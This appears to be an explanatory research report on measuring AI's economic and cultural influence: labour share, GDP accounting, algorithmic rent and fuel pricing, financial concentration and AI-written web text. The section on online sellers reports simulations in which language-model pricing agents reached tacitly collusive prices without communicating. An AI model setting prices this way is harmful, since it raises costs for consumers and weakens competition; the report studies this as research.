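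Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that AI didn't cause the record low in workers' share of US income. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring after the pandemic. Companies kept most of those gains as profit. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, is less certain and includes early effects of AI among the possible explanations for the productivity trend.

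The timing strongly supports Daco on the long decline. By the early 2010s, a decade before ChatGPT, the labour share had already fallen by 9 to 12 of the 13.5 points it has lost in total. The timing is much weaker evidence about the latest drop, from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third, because companies were adopting AI quickly by then. Over the year to the third quarter, profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent, while their labour cost per unit fell 0.8 percent.

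Figures for such short periods call for caution. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent and cut its estimate of second-quarter hourly pay growth by one percentage point, both at annual rates. Revisions of that size could easily hide a modest effect of AI or create the appearance of one.

Daco thinks AI has increased concentration, because large firms usually capture the first gains from a new technology. That suggests AI could lower the labour share without replacing workers, if a few firms could raise prices and keep the extra revenue. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects the outcome to depend on whether AI becomes a cheap commodity or is controlled by a few dominant firms. As of November 2026, he saw "relatively little displacement" of workers.

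### Comparing people with more and less exposure

To attribute a fall to AI, economists must estimate what would have happened without it. They usually rank occupations or industries by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do, and compare changes over time between the more and less exposed. If employment falls 5 percent in exposed occupations and rises 3 percent in the others, the estimated effect is −8 percentage points. This estimate is right only if employment would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without AI.

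Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used this approach in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), with payroll records from the American company ADP. They found that after generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Their estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as financial trouble at a company that employs many young programmers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

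In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used language models saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but neither earnings nor hours changed noticeably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

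Both results can be right, because a sharp fall in hiring of young Americans would barely show in the average earnings of Danish workers of all ages. However, the American comparison could reflect anything else that affected exposed occupations at the same time, such as the rise in interest rates that ended a hiring boom in technology. The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unaided.

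*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by Highfill and Samuels, uses the accounts that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles for each US industry. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and a shift towards younger, less educated workers, the opposite of what one would expect from the ADP study. The results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, though AI still appears to save labour. This sensitivity is probably the most useful finding for anyone hoping to measure AI's effect from national accounts, because it suggests that the estimates depend on when AI became widespread, which nobody knows exactly.

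None of these studies estimates AI's effect on the national labour share, and a large effect on a small group would hardly move it. If young workers in exposed occupations earned 1 percent of all pay, a 13 percent cut in their employment would lower the labour share by only about 0.07 percentage points. The studies could also understate AI's total effect. Someone who can't get work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and push down wages there, which hurts the unexposed group too and narrows the gap between the groups.

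Researchers would also have to separate displacement from a change in the mix of industries. Suppose industries with a labour share of 60 percent produce 90 percent of national income, and a capital-heavy AI industry with a labour share of 30 percent produces the rest. The national labour share is 57 percent. If the AI industry grows to 20 percent of national income, the national labour share falls to 54 percent, even if no employer has replaced a worker. Displacement would show up as a fall in the labour share within the industries that use AI.

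### How GDP records AI

The BEA's accounts have no separate entry for AI, so AI's value is mixed into the entries for software, research, computers and business services. The accounts record AI differently depending on how a company gets it. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) works through three simplified cases, shown in the first three rows below. "Surplus" is gross operating surplus, roughly profit before depreciation.

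| Case | How the accounts treat it | Added to GDP | Pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phone company buys custom AI software for $100 | Investment | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| The phone company develops the software itself, using existing resources | Investment in research and software | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| A software firm pays $25 for an AI coding tool and sells a $100 program | The tool is an input and the program is investment | $100 | $75 | $25 |
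| A company imports a $100 AI server | Investment, cancelled by imports | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A person uses a free chatbot | No sale to record | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The accounting treatment in the row for in-house software can lower the labour share even when nobody loses pay or work. The accounts already include the staff's wages, so the whole value of the new software appears as surplus. If a firm pays workers 60 and has a surplus of 40, and the same staff also build software worth 10, the firm's contribution to GDP rises from 100 to 110 and its labour share drops from 60 to 54.5 percent. Part of a falling labour share could therefore come from companies developing more of their own AI software.

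In the case of the coding tool, Highfill and colleagues warn against valuing AI's contribution at $25, because the tool may also have made the programmers much faster. That gain would end up in the software firm's surplus, where nobody can distinguish it from the proceeds of good management. The $25 entry also wouldn't show who made the decisions, since it would be the same whether the programmers checked every line or accepted everything the tool wrote.

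According to Roytburg, US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. GDP calculations add these computers as investment and subtract them as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Any effect has to come later, from what companies produce with the machines.

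Free services are missing from the accounts for a different reason. GDP counts what people pay, so a free chatbot that helps someone choose a mortgage or decide how to vote adds nothing to household spending. The accounts also don't record a separate sale when a company's own model answers questions from its staff. These could be some of the most influential uses of AI.

### AI's share of output

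National accounts have no separate entry for AI, but economists have started to estimate one. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI as if it were a separate industry and put US spending on AI computing power at roughly $250 billion a year. Conversable Economist (2026) notes that this spending is clearly part of GDP. It equals around 0.8 percent of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion.

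The same researchers estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew about 2,600 percent a year, or 27-fold. The adjustment counts how much computing each dollar buys and how much more a model can do with it. By another measure, AI is less than 1 percent of the economy. Both figures can be true because the price of AI has fallen so fast.

A small example shows why this matters for influence. A bank pays $1 each for an AI system to assess a million loan applications a year. The price then falls 90 percent, to 10 cents, and the bank uses the system for five million decisions, including overdrafts and credit limits:

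spending before = $1.00 × 1 million = $1 million

spending after = $0.10 × 5 million = $500,000

The bank's spending halves, and so does its contribution to AI's share of GDP if everything else stays the same. Yet AI now takes part in five times as many decisions. Use would have to rise tenfold to keep spending level. The share of GDP can also overstate AI's influence, as when companies spend heavily on data centres that hardly anyone uses yet.

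Adjusting for price partly fixes this. At the old price, the bank's five million decisions would count as $5 million of output, so the quality-adjusted figure rises fivefold. But that figure still wouldn't show whether loan officers could override the system or whether the bank could operate without it.

An official figure would probably appear in a satellite account, a supplementary table that gathers activity scattered across ordinary industries. The BEA already publishes one for the digital economy, which was 10 percent of GDP in 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how to build one for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and then trace the output, jobs and pay to particular industries.

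The second step is the difficult one. The US tables have product categories as detailed as three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none solely for AI. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips. A commercial tracker has revenue figures for AI hardware and software, but the agency might not be able to afford it. Company accounts are free but cover only some suppliers. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some spending, but the foundation hasn't asked consistently since. New official surveys would take many years to produce usable data.

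Even a perfect satellite account would describe the production of AI, including what AI companies pay their staff, but not how dependent customers had become. It also wouldn't quite provide the separate AI category that Kulveit and colleagues want, because accountants assign income to the owners of software and machines. To calculate AI's share of income, accountants would have to decide how much of a company's surplus came from AI and how much from its brand, buildings or other software.

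### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus had earlier searched national accounts for signs of a transformation. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015, examines the idea that progress in computing will feed on itself until economic growth accelerates sharply. Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like if such a singularity were approaching, rather than guessing what future computers might do.

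The answer depends on how easily capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1, adding machines raises capital's share of income. If it is below 1, machines make the remaining human work more valuable and labour's share rises. Suppose labour's share starts at 60 percent and capital per worker grows tenfold. Labour's share then falls to about 49 percent if σ is 1.25, but rises to about 73 percent if σ is 0.8.

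Nordhaus derived several tests from this reasoning. Before a singularity, productivity growth should speed up, wages should rise rapidly, capital should take a growing share of income, and the capital stock should grow faster than output. Information technology should make up more of that stock, and people should spend a larger share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and the role of information technology were rising, but far too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

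The 2026 data are similarly split on the tests that can be run with the latest US release. The labour share is at a record low, so capital's share is up. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, but a single quarter doesn't establish a trend. Real hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent over the year, so wages are not rising quickly.

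A negative result is less reassuring about influence than about growth. In the loan example, a 90 percent price cut led to a fivefold rise in use, a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7. Spending on AI fell, so the demand test would count against a singularity even though the bank handed more decisions to AI. Low spending on something, such as tap water, doesn't mean people could easily manage without it.

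The tests may also react late. Highfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percent a year, far too little to notice in quarterly figures. AI has since improved much faster than many economists expected, so its effect may well be larger. But companies could still hand a good deal of judgment to AI before productivity statistics showed it clearly.

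Workers in Nordhaus's singularity get rapidly richer through rising wages, unlike in the outcome most people fear, but their share of income shrinks towards zero. Workers could therefore lose relative influence even while their pay rises. Today's combination of slow pay growth and a falling labour share looks more like a shift of income towards owners than like Nordhaus's boom.

### Taxes and the oil states

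The labour share also affects how much governments depend on taxing their citizens' work. One indicator of that dependence is the labour-tax share, which is taxes on work divided by total government revenue.

The share of US federal revenue that comes from taxes on labour is hard to calculate because individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains as well as wages. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes made up about 35 percent of revenue, individual income taxes 49 percent and corporate taxes 11 percent, so labour taxes made up somewhere between 35 and 84 percent. Narrowing that range would require splitting each taxpayer's bill by type of income.

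In a simplified example, a country's labour earns 60 and pays tax at 30 percent, while capital earns 40 and pays 15 percent. The government collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, so the indicator, the labour-tax share, is 75 percent. If AI then moves 20 of income from labour to capital, the government collects 12 from labour and 9 from capital. Total revenue falls from 24 to 21, and the labour-tax share falls to 57 percent. Raising the tax on capital to 20 percent would restore revenue to 24, but it would also lower the labour-tax share to 50 percent, making the state even less dependent on workers for revenue.

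Many people would want that tax increase anyway, because it could pay for benefits to those who lost income. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, modelled how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund payments worth 11 percent of GDP. If the public received about 15 percent of the income that AI generates for its owners, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do. If the public received 33 percent, about 3.2 times would be enough. Governments could also collect the money as owners, like Abu Dhabi or Singapore, and that income might not appear in tax statistics.

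Nayebi also finds that concentrated AI markets make the payments easier to fund, because monopoly profits give the state more to tax, but doesn't recommend concentration for this reason. A government that depended on those profits would have a motive to protect the companies earning them. Tracking the sources of its revenue could reveal that motive years before any policy changed.

The best evidence that such dependence changes politics comes from countries with oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One proposed reason is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so citizens make fewer demands. Haber and Menaldo challenged Ross's finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over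 much longer periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

If Haber and Menaldo are right, a falling labour-tax share would be weak evidence that citizens were losing influence in an established democracy. AI could still weaken citizens' influence more than oil does, because even the richest oil state needs willing people to staff its ministries, police and army, and a government could use AI for much of that work. But oil states can sell to foreigners, while AI companies in a large economy need many domestic customers with incomes to spend.

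Tax law can also change the labour-tax share without any change in who does the work. The United States cut its main corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2018, and a cut like that raises the labour-tax share because companies contribute less. Workers would appear more important to the state's finances, even though the tax change favoured the owners of capital. Analysts could avoid this mistake by recalculating each year's revenue at constant tax rates and checking whether the labour-tax share still changed.

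## Can price and trading data show that many firms follow the same few AI systems?

Price data can show that many firms follow the same system, but usually only when researchers know which firms use it. The best evidence comes from American apartment rentals. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) found that landlords who used the same pricing program set rents more like a single owner than like competitors. There is much less evidence from financial markets, because few regulators track which AI models inform trading decisions.

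A low HHI can hide this kind of influence, as when one program recommends rents for a hundred small landlords.

### How a hundred firms can act like three

Imagine 100 lenders of equal size, each estimating how likely borrowers are to default. Every estimate is somewhat wrong. If the errors are independent, those that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low. If the lenders share a model or a data source, many of them make the same mistake at once. When one lender's error has variance σ² and any two lenders' errors have correlation ρ, the average error of n lenders has

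variance = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

With 100 lenders and no correlation, the variance is 1 percent of σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.307, or about 31 percent. Roughly three independent lenders would give the same result, since 1 ÷ 0.307 is about 3.3. Even a thousand lenders would only lower the variance to about 30 percent.

Supplier shares give a rough idea of ρ. With the four suppliers from the earlier HHI example, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, two random lenders have a 30 percent chance of sharing a supplier. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 between lenders that share a supplier and zero otherwise, the average correlation is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the hundred lenders are equivalent to about four. But a count of suppliers can make a market look more diverse than it is, because different suppliers may train their models on much of the same data.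 If that creates a correlation of 0.2 between their customers' errors, the average rises to 0.38 and the hundred lenders are equivalent to fewer than three.

The calculation is about errors, which are harder to measure than decisions. If a hundred lenders all turn down the same applicant, they may all be right. To check, we would need to know whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe if the applicant never got a loan.

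Pricing programs can also align firms' prices without making any errors. One program might recommend the rents that earn the most for its landlord customers as a group, or separate programs might each learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the 2016–2018 records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival.

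For each station and habit, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

A station with a talented new manager might both buy software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it was. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. Head offices often help their stations adopt new technology, and a brand's decision shouldn't depend on who manages one station.

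Adoption raised margins by about 9 percent on average, but margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 38 percent if both adopted, and didn't change if only one did. The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain, since Assad and colleagues estimated it at 28 percent in a 2020 draft. In the version they published in 2024, they also found this pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

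These comparisons rule out some innocent explanations. A margin is the price minus the wholesale cost, so a rise in the oil price can't explain the result. If the software had just forecast demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. Margins took about a year to start rising, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned that a rival would match any price cut.

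However, the three habits show only that a station probably used some pricing program. Two stations that bought from the same supplier look the same in these data as two that bought from different ones. The study is therefore good evidence that algorithms can weaken competition, but it can't show whether a few suppliers were responsible.

### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim worked out which pricing program each property manager used from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles. They combined this with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such a program. RealPage, a Texas software company, had more than 95 percent of the users after buying its main competitor in 2017. That share alone contributes over 9,000 points to the HHI for pricing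 software, while apartment ownership was far less concentrated in many cities.

The software could change rents by helping landlords respond faster to the market or by leading them to coordinate. During a boom, both would produce higher rents and more empty apartments. During a recession, faster responses would lower rents and fill more apartments, while coordination would raise rents and leave more apartments empty. Between 2008 and 2010, landlords with the software cut rents and filled more apartments than other landlords did, so at least part of its effect came from helping them respond to the market.

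Calder-Wang and Kim also looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the program had only made landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of nearby landlords using the competing program had no clear effect. Since differences in costs could still have produced this pattern, they also estimated how renters choose between apartments and tested which kind of pricing best fit the data. Before the merger, the data fit better with users of the same program maximising their joint profit than with each maximising its own, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

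This contrast is the study's most persuasive evidence. Local news, wages and building costs should affect users of both programs, so they can't easily explain why only users of the same program appeared to coordinate.

The size of the effect is less certain. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to rents in 2019, across 4.2 million apartments. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It put the cost at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had competed, which corresponds to Dahl's p₂.

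Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose results appear in a PYMNTS article, give a reason to expect a small effect. When nearly every apartment is full, a landlord's competitors have few vacancies for renters who leave, so the landlord gains little by coordinating with them. A landlord may also leave an apartment empty hoping for a higher rent later, so vacancies alone are weak evidence of coordination.

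Pooled data could also raise rents without coordination, because landlords with better information may set different prices even while competing. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to distinguish the effects of shared information from those of coordination. They calculate which landlord costs could explain the observed rents under any arrangement of information among competing landlords. If none of those costs is plausible, coordination becomes the more likely explanation.

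### What the RealPage cases revealed

Lawsuits have revealed details that price data could not. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of RealPage's products used landlords' private records, including rental applications, new leases and expected vacancies, to recommend prices to competing landlords. The department also alleged that the products' built-in rules tended to push rents above the competitive level.

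The share of recommendations that landlords accept is a poor measure of RealPage's influence. The government's complaint acknowledged that landlords rejected the recommendations more often than they accepted them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), and courts in private cases have treated landlords' discretion as a point against price-fixing claims. But a landlord who rejects a recommended rent of $2,000 and charges $1,980 might have charged $1,900 without the software. A high acceptance rate can also mislead, because the program may, like Dahl's chameleon, only match what the landlord would have chosen anyway.

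RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the government bars it, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. Private data used for training must be at least 12 months old, and RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation. In October 2026, a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the settlements ended the claims against them without a ruling on who was right.

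The new limits on data create a natural experiment. If pooled data raised rents, rents in buildings that use RealPage should fall relative to those in similar buildings nearby, especially where many landlords use it. Researchers would need each building's rents and the date its software changed.

### Online sellers and language models

Many online sellers use repricers, simple programs that set a price by applying a rule to a competitor's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) cites a study by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Another study, by Brown and MacKay, found that prices rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others. Neither mechanism requires the sellers to share an AI system, so high prices in an online shop are weak evidence of concentrated AI influence.

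Language models may now be taking over some of this work. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, according to Keppo, Li and colleagues in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). They also say such uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the evidence comes from simulated markets.

Lee put four sellers in such a market and had language models set their prices for 200 rounds, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. The models could see one another's past prices but couldn't communicate. In the table, a collusion index of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

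| Models setting the prices | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Sellers could earn collusive profits without sharing a model, and sharing one did not guarantee them. The highest index came from a mixture of two models, while the four GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers left. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model, so a rule requiring competing shops to use different AI suppliers might achieve little.

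The opening prices are more useful for detecting a shared model than prices in a settled market, where sellers that use different models can also end up within a few cents of each other. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Investigators might therefore learn more from the first prices that shops set for a new product than from the prices of established ones. The method wouldn't catch every model, since GPT and DeepSeek sellers opened at widely varying prices.

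How a company deploys a model also affects the prices it sets. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that models that saw competitors' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. Knowing that two shops use the same model is therefore not enough to predict whether they will compete.

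Keppo and colleagues found that access to data also affected prices. Two copies of a DeepSeek model that aimed for long-term profit set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. When one copy had less information about its competitor's past prices, the figure fell to 7 percent. Pairing a large model with a small one had little effect, with prices 21 percent above the competitive level. These results lend some support to the RealPage settlement's approach, which restricts the data rather than the software.

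Simulations also show why high prices don't prove that firms are coordinating. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes two firms that each use standard statistics to estimate demand and then maximise their immediate profit. They never communicate or punish each other for cutting prices, yet both occasionally raise prices to collusive levels before competition returns.

### Banks and trading

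The worry in finance is that funds relying on the same model could all sell the same assets at once and turn a small fall in prices into a large one. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes ways to watch for this. The board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, says that no direct measure is available yet, such as a measure of how AI models interact in a market. It suggests three substitutes:

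- the number of institutions that use each popular model or source of training data
- the statistical association between AI adoption and the volatility or co-movement of asset prices
- how far AI systems trade, lend or allocate money without human involvement.

The board treats dependence on suppliers as a separate risk, though it can also make institutions act alike. To track this dependence, the board suggests counting the critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers. It also suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services, which helps show how easily a bank could switch.

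This monitoring was at an early stage when the board surveyed its members in early 2025. Of the 28 respondents, fewer than half gathered AI monitoring data every year, none did so more often, and only a few had any data on market correlations. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has used patent applications for AI in algorithmic trading as an indicator, along with interviews with investors and AI suppliers. Patents are easy to count, but the count may miss banks that rent their models from technology companies.

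*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three most common cloud providers made up 73 percent of all the cloud providers that firms reported. The equivalent shares were 44 percent for model providers and 33 percent for data providers. Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022.

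If the three leading cloud companies split their combined share equally, they would contribute about 1,780 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and an unequal split would contribute more. The total is therefore almost certainly above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration. The equivalent minimum for the top three model suppliers is only about 645 points. But these shares come from counting the suppliers that firms reported, so a model used to summarise meetings could count as much as one used to approve mortgages.

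The survey could also understate how much firms depend on the same models. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms report a model they bought and then modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Two banks might buy different products without knowing that both run on the same underlying model. The 2024 figures are also already old for such a fast-moving technology. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority scheduled their next survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

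ChatGPT outages offer a more direct test. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between these outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage temporarily removes the AI system, so it gives a rough estimate of p₂. The estimate would be misleading if busy news days caused outages by overloading ChatGPT.

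Even if ChatGPT caused those differences, they show only that it affected trading. Some of its users might have bought while others sold. Testing whether it made their trades more alike would require checking whether their orders became less similar during an outage. In October 2025, the board still saw little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes.

### Separating shared AI from other causes

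Firms behaved alike long before they had AI. Airlines raise fares when fuel gets expensive, and investors sell when a central bank surprises them. Each explanation predicts a slightly different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI system | Users of the same system act more alike than users of different ones, especially after an update | Each firm's system and version, with the time of each decision |
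| Common news | Firms react together whichever system they use | Exact times of news and trades |
| Common costs | Prices rise together, but margins don't | Wholesale prices, wages and other costs |
| Ordinary herding | Firms copy what they can see, after a delay | The sequence of trades, and decisions that competitors can't see |
| Older algorithms | The similarity began before firms adopted the new AI and continues when it fails | Records from before adoption and during outages |

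Loan rejections are a good example of decisions that competitors can't see. A bank can copy a competitor's advertised interest rate, but it usually doesn't know which applicants the competitor has rejected. If banks with the same AI supplier wrongly rejected the same people more often than other banks did, herding would be an unlikely explanation.

Researchers could first remove the part of each fund's trades that market-wide price movements and news explain, then compare the remaining trades between pairs of funds. If these trades had a correlation of 0.35 among funds with the same model and 0.20 among funds with different models, the gap of 0.15 would be a first estimate of the model's effect. This estimate would be too high if similar funds tended to choose the same supplier. For example, two funds that specialise in oil companies might buy the same software and also trade alike for reasons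 unrelated to it.

Model updates could help solve this problem. If a supplier changed its model and its customers' trades shifted together that day while other funds' trades did not, the funds' long-standing similarities couldn't explain the shift. News that mattered only to those customers still could, so researchers would need to study many updates. They would also need trading records that identify each fund, matched to the supplier's records of which model version the fund used.

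News is the hardest cause of similar trading to separate from shared AI use, because language models also process the news. When a hundred funds use one model to interpret a central bank's statement, both the statement and the model affect their trades. Cases in which the model misinterprets the statement would be the most informative, because funds that rely on the model would trade in the wrong direction together, while other funds that saw the same news would not.

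## How much published text is written by AI, and how reliable are the estimates?

AI wrote most of the text in about half of the articles that appeared online in early 2026. Estimates of the AI-written share of all English-language web pages, old and new, range from 10 to 33 percent. That range is surprisingly wide, given that the low and high estimates come from the same web archive and the same AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote or heavily edited a text.

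These figures are the closest available to Kulveit and colleagues' main cultural indicator, AI's share of widely consumed content, but they count published text whether or not anyone reads it.

### What researchers counted

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the same archive, in all languages and from 2019 to August 2026.

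Other researchers looked only at new text. The marketing agency Graphite examined 55,400 online articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites that the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 newspaper articles for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The AI-detection company Pangram analyzed corporate press releases, as Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*.

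| Text counted | Date | What counted as AI | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more, out of 1 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Detector score of 0.2 or more, out of 1 | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited, corrected for errors | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
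| English-only web pages | August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited, corrected for errors | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| New English articles | January–March 2026 | Most of the text | 50% | Graphite |
| New English websites | First half of 2025 | AI-written or AI-assisted, judged on one paragraph | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| US newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | Any part of the article | 9% | Russell and colleagues |
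| Press releases on PR Newswire | June 2026 | Any AI-generated text | 48% | Aerts |

Pew Research Center's estimate of the share of pages containing AI text rises from 10 to 35 percent when it leaves out pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because hardly any of those contain AI text. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew notes in its methodology that these are not a random subset of the web.

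Pew's 35 percent matches the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems because Dolezal and colleagues studied sites that were new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's pages could date from any time between late 2022 and July 2026. If AI's share of new pages has been rising, it must be above 35 percent among Pew's newest pages.

Graphite found the highest share even though it counted an article only if AI wrote most of it. The likely reason is its sample, which included only pages with a publication date and the hidden labels that identify a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who want search traffic have a reason to add such labels and to produce articles cheaply.

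Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all web pages has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. A steady share of new articles can raise the share of all pages for a while, as new pages replace old ones, but the growth should slow. Suppose a web of 100 pages replaces 20 each year, and half of the new ones are AI-written. If 10 of the 100 are AI-written at the start, the web loses about 2 of those and gains 10, so the number of AI-written pages rises by 8. Once that number reaches 30, the web loses about 6 and gains 10, so it rises by only 4. The faster growth must therefore come from something Graphite didn't count, such as shop pages or old pages that companies rewrote with AI, or from a detector that has become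 better at catching AI text.

### How detectors work

Most detectors, including Pangram, are classifiers trained to distinguish texts by people from similar texts that AI models wrote or edited. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labelled examples. It measures how unlikely a text's words are according to a language model, then divides that by how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another. AI text tends to get a low score because models mostly choose words that other models also rate as likely.

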